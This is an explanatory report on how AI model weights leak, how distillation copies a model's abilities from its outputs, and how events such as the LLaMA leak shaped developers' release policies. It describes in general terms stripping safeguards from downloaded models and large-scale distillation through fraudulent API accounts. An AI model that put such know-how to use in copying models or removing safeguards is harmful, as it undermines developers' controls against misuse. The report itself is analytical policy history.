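# Leaks, distillation and unauthorised copies of AI models, and their effect on how openly AI developers release their work

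## How AI models are released, and how they spread without permission

The companies and research groups that develop AI models decide how much of each model other people may use, inspect or keep. Some publish the whole model for download, while others keep it on their own computers and sell access to its answers. Models and their abilities have still spread repeatedly without the developers' permission. People have leaked model files, removed the safeguards from published models and trained new chatbots on the saved answers of older ones. American developers have also recently accused rival companies of using fake accounts to collect answers on a very large scale.

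In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) charted prominent generative models from 2018 to 2022 and found that large companies were moving towards closed releases. She traced this trend back to OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019. The trend therefore began before the best-known leak, of Meta's LLaMA weights in 2023, which makes it hard to attribute developers' secrecy to leaks alone. Leaks and copying may have changed what developers do, or they may have sped up, and perhaps given developers an excuse for, changes that were coming anyway.

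### Weights, APIs and legal terms

A language model consists of billions of learned numbers, called weights, and some fairly ordinary software that uses them to turn a prompt into an answer. The weights are the valuable part. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts. The weights are stored as files, and a copy works as well as the original. Anyone with a copy can run and alter the model without the developer's involvement.

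An application programming interface (API) lets people use a model without having a copy of it. A customer's program sends a request to the developer's computers (or a cloud provider's), which run the model and send back the answer. The weights stay on those computers. Toby Shevlane, a researcher on AI governance, introduced the term "structured access" for this kind of arrangement. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes how it lets the developer enforce rules on use, monitor customers and revoke their access. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used this control in 2026 when it suspended its customers' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it later restored.

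Developers also set legal terms for the use of their models. Published weights come with a licence that sets out what the downloader may do with them. Meta's Llama licences are restrictive, and Meta does not publish its training code, so specialists usually call the Llama models open-weight and not open source. API customers accept terms of service instead. The major developers' terms have for years included a no-competing-models clause, which forbids customers to use a model's outputs to develop a rival. According to Interconnects, a newsletter by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, American academics and builders of open models worried a lot about the clause in 2022 and 2023, but as of early 2026 nobody had taken action against the smaller builders. Such terms do not stop the copying itself, and a person who finds leaked weights or saved answers on a public website may never have accepted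 any terms.

### From fully closed to fully open

Solaiman, who works at the model-hosting company Hugging Face, counted six levels of release, while the *International AI Safety Report* lists seven. At the most closed level, outsiders have no access to the model, as with Google's Flamingo. The next level is hosted access through a single app or website, as with the image generator Midjourney, followed by access through an API. Some APIs also let customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own examples) while the developer keeps the weights.

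The next step, a large one, is to release an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1, whose weights anyone can download. A few developers also publish the training data and code, either with some restrictions on use, as the BigScience research collaboration did with BLOOM, or with none.

A developer can also choose who gets access to a model, and when. In a staged release, it opens access gradually and watches what happens at each step. In a gated release, it gives access only to people it has approved. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model offered in two forms. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations in security or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

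Restricting access works much better for hosted models than for downloads. As Solaiman pointed out, a developer that hosts a model can cut off a user's access, but one that sends weights to approved researchers cannot fully monitor what they do with the files, and researchers share things within their circles. A single careless recipient can therefore leak the model. Solaiman still thought it worth restricting downloads to approved researchers, because doing so puts some obstacle in the way.

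Developers have good reasons to publish weights. The *International AI Safety Report* mentions benefits for research groups that could never afford to train a leading model, for adaptation to under-resourced languages, and for users who want to keep sensitive data on their own machines. But developers cannot recall weights once they are published. GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but anyone who already has a copy can keep it or post it elsewhere. The developer also cannot force a repair on copies that other people run. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) covers some tools for use after release, including watermarks in the weights and tests that infer which base model a variant descends from. People can defeat both with some effort, and even when the tools work, they only identify a copy.

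### How distillation works

Developers can also copy some of a model's abilities by training another model, the student, on the outputs of the first, the teacher. This is called distillation, and developers routinely use it to make small, cheap versions of their own large models. Anthropic's announcement *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of distilling Claude without permission through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, but it calls distillation itself "a widely used and legitimate training method".

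In *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, a paper on machine translation, Kim and Rush (2016) developed the form of distillation most relevant here. They used a large model to translate their training sentences, then trained a smaller model on those translations instead of the human ones. The best of the smaller models ran ten times faster than the large one, with little loss in quality.

The steps are the same with a chatbot. Somebody sends the teacher many prompts, saves each answer with its prompt, and trains the student to make those answers likely. For example, in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained several small open-weight models on answers from OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat to 200,000 prompts sampled from a public set of chatbot conversations.

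"Likely" has an exact meaning. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token it could write next. Training adjusts the student's weights to lower this loss:

$$L = -\sum_{t} \log p_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y_t$ is the token in position $t$ of the teacher's saved answer. The sum covers only the answer's tokens. The student predicts each one from the prompt and the earlier tokens of the answer, and the loss is high when it gives a low probability to the token the teacher wrote. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SODA*, call training with this loss the dominant approach when only a teacher's text is available.

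Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia and the teacher answered "It is Canberra", which is three tokens if each word counts as one. Before training, the student gives "It" a probability of 0.6, "is" 0.9 and "Canberra" only 0.2, because it rates "Sydney" as more likely. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.51 + 0.11 + 1.61 = 2.23. Most of that comes from "Canberra", the one word where the student's top prediction differs from the teacher's answer, and training adjusts that prediction most strongly. Later in training, the three probabilities might be 0.8, 0.95 and 0.7, for a loss of 0.22 + 0.05 + 0.36 = 0.63. The student is now more likely to give the teacher's answer, though it was trained without access to the teacher's weights.

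An older form of distillation, which Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced in 2015, uses more information. The student matches the teacher's full list of probabilities at each step, including those for tokens the teacher did not write. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation*, illustrate the gain with a picture of a cat. The label "cat" gives the student a single fact. A teacher that assigns 0.72 to cat, 0.20 to fox, 0.06 to dog and 0.02 to rabbit also reveals that this particular cat looks more like a fox than a dog. The usual measure of the mismatch is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

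$$D = \sum_{v} q(v) \log \frac{q(v)}{p(v)}$$

where $q$ is the teacher's probability for token $v$, $p$ is the student's, and the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. Take the third word of the Australian answer again. If the teacher gave Canberra 0.90, Sydney 0.08 and Melbourne 0.02 where the student gave 0.20, 0.70 and 0.10, the divergence would be 1.15, and it would reach zero only once the student had all three right. A copier who sees nothing but the word "Canberra" has to treat its probability as 1 and all the others as 0. As the derivation in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) shows, the divergence then turns back into the simpler loss above.

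Most APIs don't give copiers a model's full token probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) found that only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, returned any token probabilities. Those endpoints covered only the 5 to 20 most likely tokens, a small fraction of a typical vocabulary. OpenAI and Google document a maximum of 20, according to the survey in *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026). Because some APIs do return partial probabilities, Interconnects slightly overstates the restriction when it calls the original technique impossible through an API, but the current disputes are about training on text.

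Hiding a model's output probabilities probably protects it less than one might expect, because a copier restricted to text may just need more of it. Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues (2026) note in *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* that a token sampled from the teacher model gives an unbiased estimate of the full objective, so with unlimited data, training on sampled tokens and matching the full probabilities aim at the same target. With limited data the results differ, but in their experiments a mixture of the two methods beat full matching alone.

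Some model outputs are also more useful than others for training a copy. Many models write a reasoning trace, a record of their working, before the final answer. Fang and colleagues describe methods that train a student model on both the trace and the answer, which can help small models because the trace breaks a hard problem into intermediate steps. A developer worried about copying therefore has a reason to hide the traces even if it still sells the answers.

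### Four routes

Models and their abilities have escaped their developers' control in four main ways.

| Route | What leaves the developer's hands | Can the developer recall it? |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked weights | The complete model | No. Websites can delete copies, but private copies remain |
| Copies without safeguards | Control over how an already downloaded model behaves | No. The developer cannot repair other people's copies |
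| Scraped outputs | Saved answers, often as a public dataset | No. The developer can block further collection |
| Large-scale distillation | Answers in bulk, and through them some of the model's abilities | No. The developer can close accounts, but the answers and the student remain |

These routes can be combined. Someone who obtains leaked weights can then remove the safeguards by retraining the model or deleting the code that filters its output. Some licences allow people to alter a published model, and in those cases at most a particular use of it is unauthorised. Theft by hackers would have the same effect as a leak, though according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights was known as of December 2025.

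Each route justifies some policies but not others. A leak of weights is a reason to withhold weights or share them with fewer people, but not to hide reasoning traces from API customers. Distillation through fake accounts is a reason to check customers' identities. Keeping weights private does not prevent distillation, because distillation needs only the model's answers.

### Judging cause

Even where event and policy fit together, the event may not have caused the policy. Developers also close their models to protect revenue or because the models have become more dangerous, and they open them to win users. Four checks help to separate these causes:

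1. Did the policy come after the event?
2. Did the people who made the decision name the event as a reason?
3. Did developers that the event had not affected do the same?
4. Was there an earlier plan?

A leak or other unauthorised copying cannot have caused a developer to restrict its releases if the restrictions came first, but restrictions that came later prove little on their own. The developer's stated reason is better evidence, although a company that closes its models for commercial reasons has a motive to cite theft instead. If unaffected developers restricted their releases at about the same time, a shared cause such as competition becomes more plausible, though they may have been responding to a rival's leak. The most telling evidence is a plan to restrict releases made before the copying happened, but this is also the hardest to find because companies seldom publish their plans.

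This report gives each policy one of three verdicts. An event *changed* a policy if it led the developer to abandon a course it would otherwise have kept to. It *hastened* a policy if it brought forward a step the developer already planned. It *justified* a policy if the developer only cited it in support of a decision that had other causes. The same event can have different verdicts for different developers, and a verdict is provisional where there is little evidence.

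The image generator Stable Diffusion shows why judging a leak's effect requires knowing what the developer had already planned. In 2022 its developer, Stability AI, offered hosted access as a stage before publishing the weights. Solaiman recounts that the weights leaked twelve days later. Because Stability AI already meant to publish them, the leak can at most have hastened the release, though someone who looked only at the dates could conclude that it had forced the company to publish.

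## Release policy before the LLaMA leak

Meta announced its LLaMA language models on 24 February 2023, and the weights leaked about a week later. By then AI developers had been arguing for four years over how much of a language model to publish, and many had put their reasons in writing. Those documents are a baseline for judging what the leak changed.

### GPT-2 and the staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write a coherent page of text, but released only a much smaller version. It withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the uses the company feared, including misleading news articles, impersonation and automated spam.

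OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model broke with custom. Howard (2019) wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* that the field normally shared its trained models, and that academic language researchers had mostly reacted badly. Some thought the model was nothing special and that OpenAI wanted publicity. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted that it might be wrong. In its 2018 charter, almost five years before the LLaMA leak, the company had already predicted that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future".

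In May 2019 OpenAI replaced its refusal with a staged release, in which it would publish increasingly large versions while sharing the biggest ones with partners who studied their risks. The table gives each version's size in parameters, which are essentially the model's weights.

| Stage (2019) | Parameters | Share of the full model | What OpenAI reported at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Some researchers could reproduce its results |
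| May | 355 million | 23% | Many groups could already train a model this capable |
| August | 774 million | 50% | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | No strong evidence of misuse so far |

The partners found some evidence that GPT-2 could be misused. In a test by Cornell University researchers, 72% of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, though a person had helped select the GPT-2 articles. A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but considered this too low a rate to rely on. It still published the full model, partly because readers found its text only slightly more credible than the half-size version's (6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72).

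It is hard to tell what the delay achieved. The lack of visible misuse might mean that the staged release worked, or that GPT-2 was never very dangerous. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. Withholding the weights did not stop other groups from building similar models, and by August NVIDIA had trained one with 8.3 billion parameters. But according to OpenAI, nobody had yet published a model of GPT-2's full size, and two other teams had deliberately adopted a similar staged approach, one at Hugging Face and one at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington.

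OpenAI described its staged release of GPT-2 in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). The staging gave it time to study risks and benefits between releases, and according to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI considered both the staging and the research partnerships worth repeating.

### GPT-3 and the move to an API

GPT-3 was more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2, and OpenAI did not publish its weights, in stages or otherwise. From June 2020 it offered access through an API, at first only to users it had approved. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons:

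- Selling access would help pay for its research.
- The models were so large and expensive to run that few organisations other than big companies could have used the weights.
- An API let OpenAI respond to misuse, whereas with a published model "access cannot be adjusted if it turns out to have harmful applications".

OpenAI used its control over API access to review applications before customers launched them. It considered how open-ended each application was, who would use it and how the customer planned to prevent abuse. It also promised to cut off anyone who used the API for harassment, spam or disguised political campaigning. After about two years, OpenAI reported that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most. This is an argument for releasing models in a way that lets the developer monitor their use and change the rules.

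Safety and revenue were both reasons to release GPT-3 through an API, so OpenAI's documents cannot show which mattered more. OpenAI listed revenue first, and in September 2020 it also licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for Microsoft's own products. OpenAI was not selling GPT-2 and eventually released it in full, but it did not do the same with GPT-3. This suggests that money mattered, but GPT-3 was also far more capable, which made the fear of misuse more reasonable. OpenAI gave both motives again years later, in a comment to a US government agency on open model weights. It did not list leaks or theft among its reasons in 2020.

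### The argument for structured access

API access had begun as one company's product decision. Shevlane (2022) made a general case for it in *Structured Access*. He pointed out that a developer can let people use a model without giving them the model file, which they could copy.

Shevlane thought developers had spent too much effort deciding which pieces of information to withhold, because withholding a piece rarely blocks bad uses while allowing good ones. His example was DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot whose replies were often offensive. The researchers published the model without the last piece of code needed to make it produce text. People who found substitute code online could run the full chatbot, including its offensive replies, while others could not use it at all. He saw a similar flaw in GPT-2's staged release, because the smaller versions were worse at everything, not just at harmful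 tasks, and people could modify them as they liked. He also warned, more than a year before Meta's leak, that people who receive a model can easily pass it on.

He also saw that an API would not protect a model completely, because customers could still distil it, and he suggested limiting the number of requests each customer could make. The idea of restricting API access to prevent copying therefore existed by January 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

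An obvious objection to structured access is that it puts a few companies in charge of a powerful technology. Shevlane replied that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access. He also argued that publishing a model lets people use it but gives them no say in how others do, and that the already powerful may benefit most. An employee, for instance, cannot use AI surveillance software on the boss. These are fair points against the idea that open weights automatically spread power. But the outside rules were still only a proposal, so in practice developers decided who got access and profited from selling it.

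### Models for download in 2022

Other developers saw restricted access as the problem. In May 2022 Meta released OPT-175B, a model built to match GPT-3. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) objected in *OPT* that only a few rich laboratories had full access to large models, which made it hard for anyone else to study the models' biases and other faults. They published their code, a logbook of what had gone wrong in training, and smaller versions of the model with up to 66 billion parameters.

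Meta was more careful with the largest version, OPT-175B. Researchers had to apply for access and accept a non-commercial licence. Meta's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) gives preventing misuse as one reason for the licence. Zhang and colleagues also found that the model produced toxic text more often than GPT-3, and they called the technology "premature for commercial deployment". They wanted researchers to measure its limitations before companies built products on it.

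Meta (2022) reported that more than 4,500 people and institutions had applied for access by late July, and that it had approved 668 organisations in 49 countries. Staff checked each application by hand and gave priority to people with earlier publications, an institutional email address and a detailed research plan. Approved applicants received a download link. Meta could therefore choose who got the files, but it then had to trust hundreds of organisations not to share them. It used a similar arrangement for LLaMA seven months later.

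Meta also wrote that it would gather feedback before it considered extending access beyond research. Meta had therefore thought about a wider release before the leak, though its statement fell well short of a plan to publish the weights for everyone.

BigScience, a collaboration of more than 1,000 researchers, went further in July 2022 by letting anyone who accepted the licence download its model, BLOOM. BLOOM had 176 billion parameters and could write in 46 human languages. The researchers had trained it on a French public supercomputer, using a grant of computing time worth about €3 million, according to Hugging Face's *Introducing The World's Largest Open Multilingual Language Model* (2022).

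BigScience (2022) used that licence to try to control what people did with the model instead of who received it. The licence banned a list of uses and required anyone who passed the model on to hold their own users to the same bans. BigScience had first considered a non-commercial licence like Meta's. Participants explained in an account published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute that they had struggled to define commercial use, and that whether a use was commercial often mattered less to the risk of harm than other features of the use. Banning specific uses targeted harm more directly but was hard to enforce. For example, BigScience reserved the right to restrict misuse remotely but had no practical way to do so on someone else's computer. Solaiman noted that going to court takes time and money.

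Stability AI's release of Stable Diffusion in August 2022 brought open weights to a much wider public. The model could run on a consumer graphics card, while OPT-175B needed 16 specialised processors. Willison (2022), in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, called it similar to OpenAI's image generator DALL-E, but said the crucial difference was that Stable Diffusion's developers had released the whole thing.

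Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in two steps. Researchers got the weights first, under a licence that forbade them to pass the files on; its text appears in *Release under CreativeML Open RAIL M License* (Rombach and Esser, 2022). Copies got out anyway, and the AI Incident Database lists a report that 4chan users made pornographic deepfakes of celebrities with them. On 22 August, Stability AI published the weights for everyone, under a licence that allowed commercial use. The software included a safety filter that users could easily adjust.

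The leak probably hastened this planned release by a few weeks at most, if at all. On 18 August, ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) reported that the release was still weeks away, but it came four days later. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* does not mention a leak and says the preceding weeks were spent on safety and licensing. The case was an early warning to other developers that a ban on redistribution might not stop a popular model from spreading beyond researchers.

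### The GPT-4 report

OpenAI published its *GPT-4 Technical Report* on 14 March 2023, less than two weeks after the LLaMA leak. The report withholds the model's architecture, size, hardware, training data and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Given the dates, a reader could easily take this for a reaction to the leak.

The secrecy went further than before. OpenAI's 2020 paper had described GPT-3's design in enough detail for Meta's researchers to base OPT largely on the same settings. But OpenAI had already become less forthcoming about the models it sold. Solaiman mentions that outsiders had to test the GPT-3 models behind the API to work out their sizes.

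The leak came too late to have had much effect on how OpenAI released GPT-4. The model finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI spent the following months testing it and adding safeguards. On the day OpenAI published its GPT-4 report, Microsoft confirmed that its new Bing search engine, open for testing since February, already ran on the model. OpenAI had been selling access to models while withholding their weights since 2020. At most, it could have responded to the leak by deleting technical details from a nearly finished report. Public evidence neither suggests nor rules out that it did so.

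OpenAI's stated reasons also fit the market before the leak. Fortune (2023), covering LLaMA's launch, described a contest in which Microsoft was investing billions in OpenAI while Google tested its own chatbot, Bard. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge just after the GPT-4 launch that competition was then a more important reason for its secrecy than safety. Openness had also already helped a competitor, since Meta had used OpenAI's published design to build a comparable model, OPT, and give it to researchers for free. OpenAI did not mention OPT as a reason, so its influence is a guess. There is no sign that the leak changed or hastened OpenAI's secrecy, and OpenAI did not use it as a justification.

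### The position in early March 2023

By early March 2023, the leading commercial language models were closed. OpenAI sold access to its models under terms that restricted what customers could do with the outputs, and Google and its sister company DeepMind often gave outsiders no access. Solaiman found that models with fewer than six billion parameters tended to be open, while more powerful ones, especially from large companies, tended to be closed. Developers had adopted this pattern for commercial, safety and competitive reasons, not in response to a leak.

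Before the leak, it was unclear whether a large company would publish the weights of a strong language model for anyone to use. Meta had come closest, but it restricted its best model to approved researchers and ruled out commercial use. BLOOM and Stable Diffusion had no such limits, but they came from a research collaboration and a start-up. Just before the leak, Solaiman was unsure whether the push for openness would sway companies that had kept their models closed. If the leak changed anyone's mind about publishing weights, it was most likely Meta's.

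## Leaked model weights

Meta let researchers download LLaMA if it approved their applications, much as it had with OPT-175B. Within about a week, the files were circulating publicly. In July 2023, less than five months after announcing LLaMA, Meta released its successor, Llama 2, and let almost anyone use it, even commercially. People inside Meta had been pushing for open release before the leak, so the leak may not have been what led Meta to release Llama 2 openly.

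### How LLaMA got out

Meta's *Introducing LLaMA*, published on 24 February 2023, announced the model in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. Meta said it limited the licence to non-commercial use "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse". It reported that the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks with less than a tenth of the parameters. A leaked copy would therefore be useful to many people who could not run OPT-175B.

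On 3 March a user of the message board 4chan posted a torrent for Meta's language model, a link that lets people download files from one another's computers instead of a central site. According to The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*, an engineer compared the leaked model with the official one and found that they matched. Meta would not tell The Verge where the leak came from. CyberScoop reported that someone proposed adding the torrent link to Meta's own research page on GitHub.

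Programmers got the model running on ordinary computers within days. On 10 March the Bulgarian developer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, free software that runs LLaMA on a laptop. It uses quantisation, which stores each weight less precisely. Seven billion weights take up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each, but about 3.5 at 4 bits. In *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, Willison (2023) described running the smallest version on his laptop the night llama.cpp was released and the 13-billion-weight version the next morning. By 13 March other people had the smallest version working on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap miniature computer, at about ten seconds per token, and on a phone at 26 seconds.

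At those speeds, LLaMA had little practical use on small devices. It also lacked the extra training that makes a chatbot follow instructions, and The Verge judged that downloading it would do little for the average internet user. Stella Biderman, director of the research group EleutherAI, pointed out that most people did not own the hardware to run the largest version.

### How Meta and two senators responded

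Meta tried to remove the copies. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* describes an early takedown request to GitHub, after which the head of Hugging Face warned users not to upload the weights. In a copyright notice dated 20 March, Meta (2023) said that one GitHub repository and most of the copies derived from it infringed its copyright. GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories. The takedowns did not affect the torrent, which had no central copy to delete.

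A company spokesperson also defended the policy, conceding that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" but saying that the current strategy balanced responsibility and openness. Guzman (2023) reported in *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate* that Meta would not give up its open research practices. In March, Meta was publicly committed to sharing models with approved researchers and was using copyright law to keep the models from everyone else. This counts against the suspicion that it had secretly wanted the leak.

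Observers disagreed about the danger. The security researcher Jeffrey Ladish told people to expect a flood of personalised spam and phishing. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who study claims about AI, replied that people had long predicted a wave of malicious use, but no cases had been documented. A 4chan user did turn LLaMA into a chatbot that wrote hate speech on request, but he said he had downloaded the model legitimately, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. If so, Meta's vetting failed to stop him, and he did not need the leak.

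Biderman worried more about trust. She argued that companies would find it harder to share anything if people ignored the terms on which a company shared its work. Her prediction was reasonable and may have come true for developers with doubts about openness, but Meta went on to share its models more openly.

On 6 June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led a Senate subcommittee on technology and the law, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg (Hawley and Blumenthal, 2023). They accepted that open models help researchers find flaws and keep a few companies from dominating AI, but complained that Meta should have foreseen the leak and appeared to have made no meaningful assessment of the risk. They noted that LLaMA would write a message pretending to be someone's son and asking for money, which ChatGPT would refuse to do. They asked Meta how many researchers had received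 the weights, whether it had considered offering an API instead, and whether the leak had changed its plans for sharing models.

The senators had a point that the leak was foreseeable. The New York Times (2023) reported that 4,000 outside researchers received LLaMA. If each of them had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing the files on, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would do so is $1 - 0.999^{4000}$, or about 98%. Careful vetting lowers the risk per person, but with thousands of recipients it would have to lower that risk a great deal to make a leak unlikely.

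The letter did not make Meta less open with its models. The following week, VentureBeat, citing The Information, reported that Meta was working to make the next LLaMA available for commercial use.

### Whether the leak led Meta to publish Llama 2

Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023 in sizes up to 70 billion parameters. It was free for researchers and businesses, although the licence restricted companies with more than 700 million monthly users. The next day, Vaughan-Nichols (2023) offered a simple explanation in *Meta releases big new open source AI large language model*, writing that Meta had given up chasing copies and embraced the release.

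This explanation is incomplete, because the leak of the first LLaMA did not force Meta to publish a second model, whose weights it still controlled. Meta could have sold access to Llama 2 through an API, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, or kept the model for its own products. If the leak influenced the decision, it did so by changing what Meta's leaders believed about the benefits and risks of publishing.

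The best evidence that it did comes from Goldman (2024), in *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama*. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told her that he and other leaders were surprised by the demand for the leaked model. Developers and companies wrote to Zuckerberg, the chief technology officer and LeCun, who recalled people telling them, "You have to open-source that stuff." Meta's leaders then held weekly calls to debate whether to do so. Some executives feared that customers who got used to a free product would never pay for one, or that somebody would use the model for hacking. Zuckerberg made the decision by midsummer.

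The leak may also have weakened the case for caution. Meta's lawyers had warned that open release would attract regulators and give a powerful tool to people who would misuse it. By July, a strong Meta model had been available to anyone for four months, and the most visible political consequence was a stern letter. An executive could easily have concluded that the company could survive an open release. This is an inference, and LeCun's recollections date from late 2024, when Llama's success may have coloured his account of its origins.

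However, Meta was already considering open release before the leak. The New York Times reported that LeCun had urged Zuckerberg to match OpenAI's technology soon after the launch of ChatGPT, and that he had always argued that open release would attract outside developers and help Meta catch up. Zuckerberg told LeCun that evening that he agreed. LeCun's team in Paris already had a model, then called Genesis, that it wanted to release openly. The legal and policy teams objected, and executives argued about it in early 2023. Meta released the model as LLaMA, with restrictions.

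Goldman's account adds another reason for those restrictions. In November 2022, Meta released a public demo of Galactica, a language model for scientific text. The model invented research papers and produced offensive answers, and Meta withdrew the demo after three days of criticism. When asked why LLaMA was less open, LeCun said that people had directed "vitriol" at the company the last time. The restrictions on LLaMA therefore look more like a compromise after a bad experience than the result of a settled belief that Meta should keep strong models private.

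Two of Meta's statements fit this reading. When it launched LLaMA, the company said it had trained the model only on public data, "making our work compatible with open-sourcing" (quoted by The Stack, 2023). Zuckerberg later said in an interview that Meta had put off deciding whether to release the first version commercially because it still had safety questions to work through. Asked about the next version, he said the internal debate was about how to release it.

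On 26 April, less than eight weeks after the leak, he had already told investors on a call that LLaMA had gone only to researchers and that he hoped to make later work "even more open than that". He argued that Meta, unlike rival developers, did not earn money by selling access to its models, so it could afford to give one away. If other companies standardised on Meta's tools, he said, they would improve them and make Meta's own products cheaper to run. He compared this with Open Compute, Meta's published server designs, which other companies had adopted and refined. In his prepared remarks, according to Rev's *Meta Platforms $META Q1 2023 Earnings Call Transcript* (2023), he called LLaMA "quite popular" and did not mention the leak.

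LeCun was blunter in an interview NZ Herald carried in May: "The platform that will win will be the open one." Zoubin Ghahramani, a Google vice president, said in the same article that his company wanted to think more carefully about giving away details or code. Meta and Google drew opposite conclusions from the same leak, which suggests that their business positions mattered more than the leak itself.

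Competition from other open models could also explain the new licence. In May 2023 the American start-up MosaicML released MPT, and a government-backed institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon. Both became available under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that permits commercial use and is more permissive than Meta's Llama 2 licence, as OpenUK's *Meta releases Llama 2 LLM free for commercial use* (2023) pointed out. Falcon then overtook LLaMA on a Hugging Face leaderboard of open models, according to *Falcon Ascends*. Willison had predicted in March that LLaMA would end up as little more than a proof of concept unless Meta relaxed its terms.

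Zuckerberg made his April remarks before these rivals appeared, so they cannot have started Meta's shift. They may well have influenced the details, because a company that wanted outside developers to standardise on its model could hardly forbid businesses to use it while two competitors allowed them to. The rivals also show that AI developers could decide to publish a commercially usable model without having suffered a leak.

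Each of the three possible verdicts therefore has something behind it:

- *Changed.* Before the leak Meta had no known plan for a commercial release, and its lawyers had just won restrictions on LLaMA. The leak produced a wave of demand that surprised the leaders who made the decision.
- *Hastened.* LeCun wanted an open release before the leak, and Zuckerberg largely agreed with him. The leak gave them months of evidence that outsiders wanted the model and could improve it.
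- *Justified.* Meta used LLaMA's popularity to defend Llama 2. In the announcement, Meta (2023) cited more than 100,000 requests for access and said that outside testing would make models safer.

The third is the weakest, because Meta cited requests for access and never cited the leak. The choice between the other two depends on whether LLaMA would have attracted the same interest without leaking. Some of that interest would have come anyway, since Stanford University's Alpaca, one of the best-known early adaptations, came from researchers with approved access. But hobbyists and businesses that did not qualify for access could experiment only because the weights had leaked, and the demand LeCun remembered came from them.

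The leak probably hastened the publication of Llama 2. This conclusion is provisional because, before the leak, Meta's leaders were strongly inclined towards open release but had no documented plan. If the leak changed any decision, it was most plausibly the one to license Llama 2 for commercial use, which Meta had explicitly ruled out for LLaMA. Meta's later conduct suggests that the leak did not convince it that keeping weights private was futile. Fortune (2026) reported that by August 2026 Meta was publishing its Glimmer models while keeping the larger Muse Spark proprietary.

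### Three other leaks

The other well-known weight leaks had much less effect on release policy. Each developer's response depended mainly on its original plans for the model.

| Leak | How the files got out | What the developer had planned | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI's image model, October 2022 | Break-in at the company's code repositories | To sell access | Announced the breach and kept selling access |
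| LLaMA, March 2023 | Unknown; thousands of researchers had copies | To share it with approved researchers | Sent takedown requests, then opened the next model |
| Mistral's "miqu", January 2024 | An employee of a customer | To let selected customers use it | Acknowledged the leak and asked for credit |
| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | Unknown | To publish it the next day | Published it on schedule |

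NovelAI, a small American company, sold subscriptions to an image generator that specialised in anime. It had built the model by training Stable Diffusion further and had launched the service only days before the break-in. The company announced that intruders had taken proprietary software and source code. The files that spread by torrent also included its image models, and hobbyists built many free anime generators on them. NovelAI had the most to lose of the three developers, because the leaked files were the product it was selling. But it still had a hosted service, paying customers and newer models to develop, so the leak gave it no reason to give its work away.

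The French developer Mistral reacted almost cheerfully when one of its models leaked. In late January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a 70-billion-parameter model called "miqu" to Hugging Face, and people who tested it noticed that it answered much like Mistral's models. Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an over-enthusiastic employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed and watermarked copy of an old model, which Mistral had made by retraining Llama 2. He merely suggested, on the page where the files were posted, that the uploader might credit the company.

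Mistral had reason to be relaxed about the leak. The model was out of date by the company's standards, it was built on weights that Meta had already published, and the leak publicised Mistral's abilities. A few weeks later, Mistral launched its next flagship, Mistral Large, only as a hosted model. The leak cannot have started this practice, because Mistral had already been offering Mistral Medium only through its API since December 2023.

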